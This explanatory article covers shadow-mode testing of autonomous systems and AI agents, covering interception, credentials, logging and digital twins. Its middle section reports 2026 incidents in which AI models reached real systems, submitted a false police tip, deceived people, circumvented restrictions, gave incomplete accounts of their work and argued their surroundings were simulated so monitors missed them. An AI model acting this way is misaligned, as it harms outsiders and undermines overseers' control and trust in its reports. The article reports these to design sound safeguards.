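# Shadow mode: running autonomous systems in observe-only operation before letting them act

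## What shadow mode is and how it differs from acting

In shadow mode, an autonomous system receives the live inputs it would receive in service and records what it would do, but does not act. The people or older system already doing the job continue to do it. Air traffic engineers, hospitals and carmakers have used shadow mode. Software companies now use it for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and calls other software to carry it out.

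In shadow mode, or observe-only operation, an autonomous system works on real cases but logs the actions it would take instead of carrying them out. Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The message goes to a member of staff as usual, and a copy goes to the agent, which looks up the order, checks the refund policy and drafts a $30 refund with a short apology. The draft goes into a log, so no money moves and the customer never reads the apology. The member of staff decides the case without seeing the agent's work. The agent's $30 refund is a proposal, meaning the action a system in shadow mode would have taken. The member of staff is the incumbent, meaning the person, team or older system that stays in control during the run.

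nlathia (2020), in *Shadow mode deployments*, describes a real case much like this one. A team had built text classifiers, programs that sort messages by type, to decide when a support desk should send customers an automated answer. The training data were old conversations with hand-made tags, some of them unreliable, and nobody knew how the classifiers would cope with recent messages. So the team put them into the live system, logged each decision and sent nothing. For a sample of the decisions the system created review tasks, and people judged them by hand. Within days the team had figures for precision (how many of the answers the classifiers wanted to send were right) and recall (how many of the messages that called for an answer they caught).

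The incumbent that stays in control during shadow mode can also be software. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes such a set-up for updating AI components in robots and similar systems. The active version and its proposed replacement receive the same inputs, but only the active version controls what the system does. A log records where the two differ.

### From testing to autonomy

Shadow mode is one of several stages before full deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on controllers that learn by trial and error, gives a typical order: offline tests, simulator stress tests, replay in a digital twin, shadow mode beside the production controller, a "canary" release to a small part of the real traffic, and then full deployment. Replay means running a system on recorded past inputs. A digital twin is a simulation that uses data from a real operation to track its state.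 Project Bluebird, a British research project on automated air traffic control, works with one.

*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), written for small and medium-sized companies, divides the later stages more finely. It distinguishes agents that search and draft but cannot write to company systems, agents that prepare an action for a person to confirm, and agents that handle narrow standard cases alone and escalate everything else. Combining the two schemes gives seven modes.

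| Mode | Who acts | Live inputs? | Do people see the output? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nobody; the events are over | No | Evaluators only | Leaks of recorded data |
| Simulation | The system, in a model world | No, unless a digital twin supplies them | Evaluators only | False confidence, if the model is wrong |
| Shadow mode | The incumbent | Yes | Evaluators only, too late or too far away to affect the case | Data leaks, extra load on live systems, an action that slips past a faulty block |
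| Advice that people see | People, who may follow it | Yes | Yes | Bad advice that somebody follows |
| Action after approval | The system, once a person agrees | Yes | Yes, before each action | Errors the approver misses |
| Limited action | The system within set bounds, people outside them | Yes | In part, often afterwards | Real errors, up to the size of the bounds |
| Autonomous action | The system | Yes | Afterwards, if at all | Real errors at full scale |

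One system can occupy several rows at once. Koch and Wellbrock sketch a customer-request agent that may open an internal ticket by itself but, in its first production stage, cannot send anything to a customer without approval. Their invoice agent cannot release a payment above a threshold on its own and cannot alter supplier records at all. It therefore makes more sense to identify the mode for each kind of action than for the agent as a whole.

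Shadow mode is most easily confused with visible advice. An agent that can't change anything is still outside shadow mode if people see its output. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a deployed customer-support agent whose tools only retrieve information, and which hands requests that need more authority to human operators. But customers read its replies, and the paper notes that some may mislead them. Replies about refunds can do damage even without a tool call. One test task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) asks an agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, when no connected tool can issue credits. In another, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and one of the wrong replies promises it, which would force the shop to either honour the promise or break it.

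Staff who see the agent's output also count as an audience. Koch and Wellbrock's 90-day plan for a first agent sets aside days 46 to 70 for a prototype and shadow mode, during which the agent runs alongside employees with no autonomous effect outside the company. They expect this to reveal, among other things, hidden correction work by employees. But an employee who corrects a draft has read it, and may have decided the case differently as a result. The setup is therefore a reasonable test of the agent's advice but a poorer way to compare the agent with employees, because the two are no longer working independently.

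### What a system misses when it only observes

A system in shadow mode does not carry out its choices, so they don't affect what happens next, including how people react. This is the essential difference from autonomous action, and it causes most of the method's limits.

Suppose the agent would have asked the kettle's owner for a photograph before paying. The customer might have sent one, or lost patience and disputed the charge with the bank, and the agent would have had to respond. In the shadow run, the member of staff paid at once, and the next message the agent received was the customer's thanks. The log now contains the agent's proposal to ask for a photograph, but no evidence of how it handles an angry customer. Over months the gap could widen. An agent that paid out too easily might attract more doubtful claims, and a shadow run would never show them.

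Engineers call shadow mode an open-loop test because the system's proposals do not affect its later inputs. Replay is open-loop for the same reason. A system deployed with real authority runs in a closed loop, where its actions do affect its later inputs. A simulation can create a closed loop artificially.

The open loop mattered little for nlathia's classifiers, because each message needed one label and a reviewer could tell whether it was right. It is a bigger problem for agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent, unlike a model that answers once, works in steps whose results feed into what it does next, so a minor early error can grow into a serious action. In a shadow run, the incumbent's choices keep resetting the situation, so such an error may never grow.

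Shadow mode could establish whether the simple classifiers' automated answers were right. But even for these classifiers, nlathia needed an A/B test to find out whether sending the answers would encourage customers to help themselves. An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old, then compares what they do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction, calling shadow mode passive and A/B testing active.

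Medical papers make a similar division. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* says that a silent evaluation measures things like missing data, delay and how often alerts fire, while a later study in which the output is shown must test whether decisions or patients' outcomes improve. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* is stricter, holding that an evaluation's ability to predict success in the clinic depends on whether it asks people to respond to the tool, which a shadow run by design does not. This point is strongest for tools that advise. An agent meant to work alone has no clinician to persuade, but its customers or patients will still respond to it.

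Shadow mode gives a system the real input stream at low risk. CORDIS's *Flight Information Exchange* describes a European air traffic programme that planned to use both shadow runs and live trials to test a system for sharing flight data between control centres. The shadow runs were meant to show that the centres could process all live radar, flight-plan and weather data quickly and stably enough, without directly affecting traffic. The live trials would directly affect traffic, so they had to include the full set of safety and security work.

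### Agents that affect each other

The missing consequences are harder to reconstruct when several agents share a task. Agents are coupled when their actions change what the others see or should do. For example, the shop might have a second agent that sends replacements. If the refund agent refunds the customer for the cracked kettle, the replacement agent should normally send nothing. In shadow mode neither proposal takes effect, so neither agent has information about what the other would have done, and the log may show two individually sensible proposals that give the same customer both a refund and a new kettle.

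People have this trouble too. Denery and Erzberger (1995), in *The Center-TRACON Automation System*, describe an air traffic controller who may be unaware of aircraft that someone else is handling on approach from another side, and so assigns a flight to the left runway when the right one would be better.

### Where the names came from

Air traffic researchers were using the phrase "shadow mode" by the early 1990s. Harwood and Sanford (1993), in *Denver TMA Assessment*, report a NASA-commissioned test of a display that forecasts arriving traffic. At Denver's control centre, one traffic coordinator used the display to make decisions "in a shadow mode" while a colleague made the decisions that counted, and two observers recorded both sets. In every rush, the coordinators agreed on whether to meter arrivals (regulate their flow into the airport). The shadowing coordinator tended to choose to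 start metering earlier, by 2.25 minutes on average, possibly because of how the display's graph plotted the traffic. In this early case, the shadowing was done by a person using a new tool rather than by a machine alone. Two years later, Denery and Erzberger described shadow-mode testing of a related tool on live traffic. The team resolved the design problems found in simulation and shadowing before starting operational tests. Much later, Tesla used the term for driving software.

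Web companies developed a similar practice for testing infrastructure. *Shadow Testing*, a page in Microsoft's guide for engineers, describes copying live requests to a new version of a service, keeping its responses from users and comparing them with those of the current version. The page also calls this "shadow deployment" or "shadowing traffic" and notes that it resembles "dark launching". Facebook (2008) used that last term for its preparations to open a chat service to seventy million users. Ordinary Facebook pages connected to the chat servers and simulated sending messages, with nothing visible on the screen, so that Facebook could find out whether the servers would handle the load. Passing such a test does not show that a system makes good decisions.

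In medicine the usual word for shadow mode is "silent". A silent trial is a shadow-mode study in which clinicians do not see the system's output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) includes this blinding in its definition and also requires testing on patients in real time, so the medical term is stricter than some business uses of "shadow mode". *An Implementation Science Framework to Develop a Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that for three months in 2019 the Mayo Clinic ran alerts for a possible inherited cholesterol disorder in "silent mode", in the background of the record system where no doctor saw them. The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* credits Anna Goldenberg, of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, with first publicising the importance of silent trials, citing a 2019 paper. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence,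 in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms. Their group has since proposed "translational trial" for a wider study that also covers human factors, law and cost.

"Shadow AI", the subject of ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, means the use of unapproved AI tools at work and is distinct from shadow mode.

### Four questions for a shadow run

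Before giving a shadowed system any authority, its operators have to answer four questions.

- Is the system really unable to act? The refund agent needs access to orders and policies to make a realistic proposal, and the same connections may give it a way to change something.
- What did it learn to face, and what did it never meet? The answer covers the requests that happened to arrive during the run, as the incumbent's handling shaped them.
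- How good were its proposals? If the agent would have paid $15 and the member of staff paid $30, the difference alone does not show who was right. That takes adjudication, an independent judgement of which answer was right when system and incumbent differ.
- Is that enough to let it act? Promotion is a decision to let a system carry out some class of action that it could previously only propose, such as refunds under $20. Demotion withdraws that permission and returns the system to a more restricted mode.

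## Blocking every route to action

Like any agent in shadow mode, the refund agent needs most of the access it would have in live operation, and its operators have to make sure that nothing it does with that access can have a real effect.

### Listing, sorting and intercepting

Operators start by listing every tool the agent can call and every credential (a password, key or token) that those tools use. They need both lists because a credential often permits more than its tool does. For example, a "look up order" tool may only read orders, but its key may also permit cancelling them, and an agent that can run its own code might use that key directly. Some routes to action don't look like tools, such as a shared folder, a job scheduler or the notes field on a support ticket.

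The next step is to sort the list by what each item can do: read, write, send, spend or delete. The shop's version might look like this.

| Tool | Class | Treatment in the shadow run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read | Keep, with a key that can only read |
| Search the refund policy | Read | Keep |
| Add a note to the ticket | Write | Intercept |
| Email the customer | Send | Intercept |
| Issue a refund | Spend | Intercept |
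| Delete a customer's saved card | Delete | Intercept |
| Web browser | All five | Remove, or replace with a tool that fetches pages from a few approved sites |

A browser or a command line can do almost anything, so operators should classify it by the worst action it allows. These classes are also useful later, because promotion out of shadow mode works best one class of action at a time.

Removing a tool is the surest way to stop its use, but it also changes what the agent proposes. Without a refund tool, the agent may tell the customer to ring the shop. Interception keeps the tool on the agent's list and puts software between the agent and the payment system. The agent calls "issue a refund" as it would in service, and the interceptor records the call without passing it on. So it makes sense to remove the tools that the agent will never have in service and intercept the ones it will. The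 interceptor also has to return a response, and the agent's next step depends on it.

The log should record each intercepted call with all its arguments. For a refund, those are the order, the amount, the payment method and the wording of the message. The log should also include the time and the version of the model and its instructions. An entry that records only "refund proposed" can't be usefully compared with the $30 refund a member of staff paid. The interceptor should write this log, because an agent's own account may leave things out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that tried to get at other models' private solutions to a problem and mentioned only a few isolated steps in its account of the work.

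A production system at Disney already has much of this isolation. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes agents that look for bad recommendations on two streaming platforms and suggest code changes. The agents have read-only access to the company's analytical data stores and change code only in an isolated copy, and a named engineer has to promote a suggestion before it goes further. Engineers see the suggestions, so this is action after approval rather than shadow mode, but a shadow run could use the same arrangement.

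### Where the block can sit

| Place | How it works | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | The prompt tells the model not to act | Misreadings, conflicting instructions, actions nobody thought to forbid |
| Tool wrapper | Software catches the call before it reaches its target | Any route that avoids the wrapper, such as code the agent runs itself |
| Credentials | The target system refuses a key that lacks permission | Other keys within reach, and targets that need no key, such as public web forms |
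| Network | Connections fail unless the destination is on an approved list | Harmful requests to approved destinations |

Only the wrapper produces a good log of proposals, but it covers only the calls that pass through it. A read-only key is stronger because the payment system itself rejects forbidden requests, whatever route they take. Network rules block forgotten routes, but they are crude and often can't distinguish a lookup from a refund when both go to the same address. A shadow run should therefore use all three. Where the system needs no replies from the live operation, a one-way data flow like Project Bluebird's is simpler.

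Nothing outside the model enforces an instruction, so it works only if the model reads it as intended, still applies it hours later and ranks it above everything else in its context. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such failures by Claude models. In one, which Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* recounts, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. In another evaluation, the same model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, its instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive,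 but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms.

Instructions can also conflict. Researchers told the unreleased OpenAI model to post some results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Indian Express reports that the model spent more than an hour getting around its technical restrictions and then posted on GitHub. The incident is also a reason not to depend on a single technical barrier.

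Instructions are still worth giving. When Anthropic re-ran parts of one security incident with added clues that the model had no authorisation, the model went ahead much less often. The wording matters too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the block fails, the second sentence is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. For the same reason, operators shouldn't tell a shadowed agent that nothing it does will take effect.

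Obeying warnings in a test also doesn't guarantee that a system will obey them elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Here the models behaved more safely in production, but that won't necessarily always be true.

### When tests reached real systems

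Technical blocks also fail, and in 2026 several failed or were missing during tests of AI models. The models were supposed to act, but only within a test environment or the limits of a task, so these tests were not shadow runs. Still, the operators were relying on the kind of boundary that a shadow run needs.

The first reports from Anthropic concerned cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. The four involved seven runs and four models. In each incident, the model was told in its prompt that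 it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew it was open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, 15 real systems installed harmful software that a model had published.

In July Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it thought the models were at fault too, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It also believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

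The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off some safety filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They included attempts to deceive real people and to add harmful code to a public software project, where a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

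The cases Anthropic reported in October are less severe but closer to ordinary office work. They fall into four groups: running commands on an outside server, submitting real forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour, Search Engine Journal reports.

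A refund agent has no instructions to break into anything, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the security exercises is unlikely in ordinary use. So the incidents are weak evidence of how often a shadowed agent would misbehave, but much better evidence of how boundaries fail and how long the failure can go unnoticed.

### Testing the block

Anthropic's staff and its partner were misinformed about internet access, and the prompts contained the same error. An auditor who interviewed the staff or read the documentation would have been misinformed too, but trying to connect would have exposed the error in seconds.

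For the shop, an engineer can create a one-cent test order in the live system, with no real customer attached. Using the agent's own environment and credentials, the engineer tries to refund the order, then checks the payment system's records to see whether any money moved. The agent's log isn't enough, because it would look the same if the interceptor had recorded the call and also let it through. The engineer then switches off the interceptor and tries again to check that the credentials alone can't issue a refund, since a working interceptor would hide that fault. To test the network rules, the engineer sends a request to an outside address that they control. The same routine applies to every tool that writes, sends, spends or deletes.

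How often to repeat the check depends on how often the set-up changes, and it is safest to assume that it has changed since the last check. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its less restricted models to check the configuration before every evaluation, allow no internet access by default and keep access keys outside the test environment. It also wants the model to look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out. People supervise this closely, the environment has no internet connection, and the model is instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic acknowledged that before the summer it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment.

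A block can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to stop. AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, though some agents misbehaved even when the task was solvable. In one of Anthropic's October cases, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. An interceptor that answers every refund request with an error could likewise lead the agent to look for another way to pay. Before the live run, operators should run a few complete cases with the block in place and look for repeated attempts or unusual workarounds.

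They also need monitoring during the run. AISI noticed its problem on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, through general security monitoring not built for the test. The false police tip was submitted on July 18, and Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic discovered it on September 28. The police had marked the tip as spam but called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since built a monitor that stops a suspicious call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

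In a shadow run, the traffic leaving the agent's environment is better evidence for a monitor than the model's written reasoning, because any unapproved connection is a fault whatever the agent's reasons. Anthropic tested a set of after-the-fact monitors that rely on written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted the argument.

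### Reads that change or reveal something

A tool in the "read" class can still do harm. The HTTP standard defines ordinary page requests as read-only, but many sites break this rule. Opening a link can confirm a subscription or use up a one-time download. Reading a message from a work queue can remove it, so the live system never receives it. A lender's credit check may be recorded on the applicant's credit file.

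ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that, in one of Anthropic's October cases, Mythos 5 was trying to get data from a website that required visitors to accept a data-use agreement, and the model accepted the agreement itself. A log might list that as a lookup, although it could commit the operator to legal terms that no employee has read.

Reads also put load on shared systems. A member of staff might open an order once, while an agent opens it 20 times as it works through the case. If they share a limit on requests per minute, the agent can use it up and leave staff with error messages. This also spoils the comparison, because the shadow run is slowing down the incumbent. A separate copy of the database avoids the problem. Where that isn't possible, the agent needs its own quota and an automatic cut-off.

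An agent's queries can also reveal information to outsiders. If the agent searches the web for a customer's name and the words "disputed charge", the search company receives both. If it follows a link in a customer's email, the sender may learn that somebody opened the link. If another company hosts the language model, that company receives the whole case. Operators can strip names from outgoing queries and limit the sites the agent may reach, but they need to know about each outside recipient first.

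### Logs, retention and ethics review

The log creates a privacy risk. If it records full arguments, it contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. This puts customer data somewhere the shop did not previously keep it, often where engineers who couldn't see the original records can read it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as their purpose requires, which is a reason to set a deletion date before the run begins.

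Investigations, however, can require keeping logs for longer. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts, and its wider search covered about 481 million of them. Disputed payments can also take months to surface. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for as long as scoring and adjudication require, and a reduced record for longer. The reduced record contains the time, tool, destination and result of each call, but no customer details. When customers ask the operator to delete their data, the operator has to delete it from both the log and its backups.

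Hospitals must also work out whether a silent trial counts as research. In the United States, the federal Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital that silently runs a purchased alert for a month, only to check that it works on its own patients, may be able to treat this as quality improvement. A team that is developing a new model or testing a hypothesis for use elsewhere is doing research, and will generally need to go to an ethics board if it uses identifiable patient records. Intending to publish doesn't by itself determine whether a project is research, according to the federal Office for Human Research Protections. Other countries draw the line differently. In doubtful cases, the board should decide before any patient data reach the system.

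Review does not always require asking every patient for consent. The US rules let a board waive consent when, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. But withholding the outputs raises another ethical problem. Suppose the hidden output flags a patient whose doctors seem to have missed a dangerous infection. Telling the doctors may help the patient but will disturb the trial, and saying nothing is hard to defend once a researcher has seen the flag. The protocol could delay all reading of outputs until the cases are over, or name a clinician who may alert the doctors under written rules. Either way, the outputs should stay out of the patient's record, where a doctor might come across them.

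### Messages between agents

Whether a message counts as an action depends on who receives it. Suppose the refund agent tells the shop's replacement agent that it has refunded the kettle. If the replacement agent is live, it may cancel a shipment the customer still needs, so the message is an action and the interceptor should stop it. If a staff member receives the message, the run is no longer in shadow mode. If both agents are in shadow mode behind the same block, the message can go through, because the block will contain anything it triggers.

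Direct messages are easier to block than indirect ones. A note on a ticket, a file in a shared folder or an entry in a common memory store is also a message if another agent reads it later. During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, although AISI was running the agents independently. Operators therefore have to trace who or what eventually reads each channel, including automatic alerts that may wake an engineer at night. OpenAI now tests whether its models carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, but in a shadow run it is safer to block such requests before they arrive.

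### A checklist for auditors

An auditor should ask for evidence of each item, since the 2026 incidents involved boundaries that people sincerely believed were in place.

- **Inventory:** a dated list of tools and credentials, including shared folders, schedulers and notes fields, with a class for each.
- **Layers:** for everything that can write, send, spend or delete, the control that stops it and a second control that would work if the first failed.
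- **Attempted writes:** results since the last configuration change, using the agent's own credentials, with confirmation from the target system's records.
- **Attempted connection:** the result of a request from the agent's environment to an unapproved address.
- **Log sample:** a random selection of intercepted calls with full arguments, and proof that none had an effect.
- **Prompt:** limits that read as instructions, with no claim that actions are harmless or simulated.
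- **Reads:** a list of lookups that can change something, and a separate quota for the agent.
- **Outside recipients:** every company that receives queries or case data, and the terms on which it keeps them.
- **Retention:** deletion dates, the names of people with access, and evidence that deletion works.
- **Ethics and privacy:** a written decision dated before the first live input.
- **Messages:** the final reader of every channel the agent can write to.
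- **Stopping the run:** the person on duty who can end it, the time the last drill took, and contacts for any outsiders it might affect. US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties, as Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports.

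## What the system sees after a proposal nobody carries out

Suppose an air traffic agent in shadow mode is watching two aircraft whose paths will cross, and it proposes that one of them turn left. The human controller, who doesn't see the proposal, lets that aircraft fly straight on and has the other one climb instead. The next radar update shows the agent the result of the controller's decision, and the agent has to base its next proposal on that situation, in which the turn it proposed never happened.

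The agent never has to decide when to end the turn or deal with a third aircraft that the turn would have brought closer, so its record may look better than its performance in service would be.

The record may also make the agent look worse. If the turn was the first step of a longer plan, the agent has to continue from partway through the controller's plan instead. If the conflict is still there at the next update, the agent may propose the same turn again, and again six seconds later. Evaluators who don't merge repeated proposals could then count one disagreement as ten.

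In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues measured driving models' errors on recorded driving, then let the same models drive in a simulator. Two models with identical errors on the recordings could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

### How errors compound

An agent might have a 1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step task, provided that every earlier step went right. In open loop, the incumbent corrects the situation after each step, so evaluators should expect about one wrong step in the whole task (100 × 0.01).

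Once the agent is allowed to act, its first error could take it somewhere it can't cope, making every step from then on wrong. In that case, the chance that it has made no error by step t is 0.99^t, so the chance that step t is wrong is 1 − 0.99^t. Over 100 steps, this adds up to an average of about 37 wrong steps. More than a third of the runs would contain no error, and the others would average about 59 wrong steps.

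Most real agents would sometimes recover from a mistake. The last column below assumes that after a wrong step, the agent has a 20% chance of getting the next one right and being back on track.

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, open loop | Closed loop, no recovery | Closed loop, 20% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 47 |

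So even a ten-step refund case could contain five times as many wrong steps as the shadow log suggests. In longer tasks, the number of wrong steps depends heavily on the chance of recovery. A shadow run can estimate the 1%, but it gives almost no evidence about the 20%, because the incumbent handles the recovery.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this kind of growth. They studied systems that learn to copy an expert. Let T be the number of steps, also called the horizon, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average chance that the system departs from the expert's choice, measured in the situations that the expert's own choices lead to. Then the system's expected total cost, J(system), obeys

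J(system) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which a departure could happen, and the other from the number of later steps it could spoil. Doubling the task's length therefore quadruples the possible extra loss.

The bound is often loose. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, it allows an extra cost of 100, which is total failure, whereas the no-recovery example above came to 37. It is this high because it assumes nothing about the system's ability to recover. It does assume that the cases in service resemble those used to measure ε, which may not be true if the shadow run covered a quiet month. Also, ε counts departures from the expert, which are not always mistakes.

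A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell avoided the squared growth with a method that lets the system act, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and trains it on the answers. If the expert could recover from any single wrong step with little further loss, the total extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But the system has to act somewhere for this to work, and in a shadow run it can't act in the real operation.

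### Four ways to carry on

The design that takes the least work **returns to the real state at every step**. The agent's next input is the next real one, whatever it proposed. There is no model to build or check, and every proposal responds to real facts. This design has all the drawbacks described so far, because evaluators learn about single proposals but very little about sequences.

This design also requires deciding what to record in the agent's history. If the history contains only the agent's own proposals, the agent will see an aircraft ignoring an instruction and may start reasoning about a broken radio. If the history presents the controller's action as the agent's own, the agent may carry on a plan it would never have started. It is probably best to record the action accurately, as the controller's. The shop's agent would then read that a colleague had refunded $30 and continue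 from there.

Another option is to **judge short stretches only**. Evaluators follow each proposal for a limited time, estimate the result, and then return to the real state. For the left turn, they could project both aircraft's paths a few minutes ahead and check that they stay far enough apart. That takes some physics and a wind forecast, but no model of how everyone in the sector would behave for the next hour. However, short stretches give errors little time to grow. In the 100-step example without recovery, starting afresh every ten steps would cut the expected number of wrong steps from 37 to about 5, although the agent would be no better. Evaluators should therefore choose the length of a stretch before they see any results, preferably ending it at a natural break such as the end of a case.

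Operators can instead **let the agent run on in a digital twin**, which simulates the left turn and supplies the agent's next input. This is the only one of the four designs in which a physical agent has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices for long. The twin is expensive to build, and the longer it runs, the more the results depend on the simulation's accuracy. The agent is also harder to compare with the incumbent, since the two will soon be handling different traffic.

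For language-model agents, operators can **supply simulated tool results**, as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations through unreleased models. When the shop's agent calls "issue a refund", the interceptor returns a success message with a made-up reference number, so the agent goes on to write to the customer. But if the agent looks up the order again, the real database will show no refund. The interceptor therefore has to keep a list of simulated changes and apply them to the results of every later lookup.

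A simulator should return failures about as often as the real system does, because one that always returns success never tests how the agent handles a declined card. Its replies also have to be believable. An agent that spots an obvious fake may conclude that everything around it is simulated, a belief that contributed to reckless behaviour in Anthropic's security exercises. A simulated payment system can't supply the customer's next message, so operators also need a simulated customer, whose replies are guesses at what a real person would say.

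These designs work well together. An operator could return to the real state by default and simulate a branch only where the agent and the incumbent differ on something important. Most of the evidence would then stay tied to real events, and only a small share of cases would need the more demanding modelling.

### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird has spent years preparing to run agents in a digital twin. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most of the UK's airspace. At the outset, when Cambridge was also a partner, Exeter described the project as a £13.75 million collaboration that aimed to have an AI system control a section of airspace in live trials.

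Karp and Iannotta, writing in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe a plan that is more cautious with real aircraft. In 2026, an agent was to receive live information about flights over England but send instructions only to digital aircraft in the twin. Researchers would compare its performance with that of the human controllers at Swanwick.

The data flow strictly one way, from the operations room to servers in the same building, then to a nearby NATS office and into a commercial cloud, where researchers work in an isolated area. "There's no way in," said Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS. An agent at the end of this chain cannot send its proposals to a real pilot.

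#### How the twin works

The twin covers the high-altitude airspace that controllers at the London Area Control Centre manage. NATS divides this airspace into 32 basic sectors. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026), a user chooses one or more sectors for the agent to control. Everywhere else, the twin replays traffic from live or recorded data. When control of an aircraft passes to the agent's sector, the twin stops copying the real flight and starts simulating it, so that the aircraft responds to the agent's instructions. The aircraft stays simulated until it leaves the airspace.

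The simulation is probabilistic because nobody on the ground has complete information about a flight. An aircraft's weight, its pilot's reaction time and the local wind all affect how it climbs and descends. The twin draws a plausible performance for each flight from a statistical model trained on past flights, and uses equations for the aircraft's energy to rule out impossible manoeuvres. The agent can look up a wind forecast but cannot see the wind that moves the simulated aircraft. Without this variation, an agent could rely on exact flight paths that real aircraft would not follow.

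The agent therefore works in a closed loop inside its sector, while realistic traffic arrives at the edge. The edge is a weak point. If the real controller is overloaded and asks a neighbour to hold back three aircraft, they also reach the agent's sector late, giving the agent help it didn't request. If the agent itself needs help, a replayed neighbour can't provide it.

People can control the neighbouring sectors in the twin at the same time, which would restore some of this give and take. Karp and Iannotta report an early trial on recorded traffic in which an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed the layer above it. The controllers then commented on the agent's work, and the Turing Institute called the results "promising".

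#### An examination for trainee controllers

The project has also given its agents an exam meant for people. New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, followed by assessed exercises they have not seen before. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team rebuilt these exercises in the twin. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute simulations. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and a separate certified assessor gave the final grades. The team left out radio communication and "human factors", such as a trainee's attitude to mistakes.

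Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that the team drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that satisfy a set of constraints. Hawk took the exam again in August, after the team revised its rules. The table shows whether the assessor found each agent's work satisfactory.

| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
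|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in everything, so neither agent has passed. Hawk has still improved substantially. In January, the assessor found three cases in which aircraft missed the height that Hawk's sector had agreed with the next sector, but found none in August.

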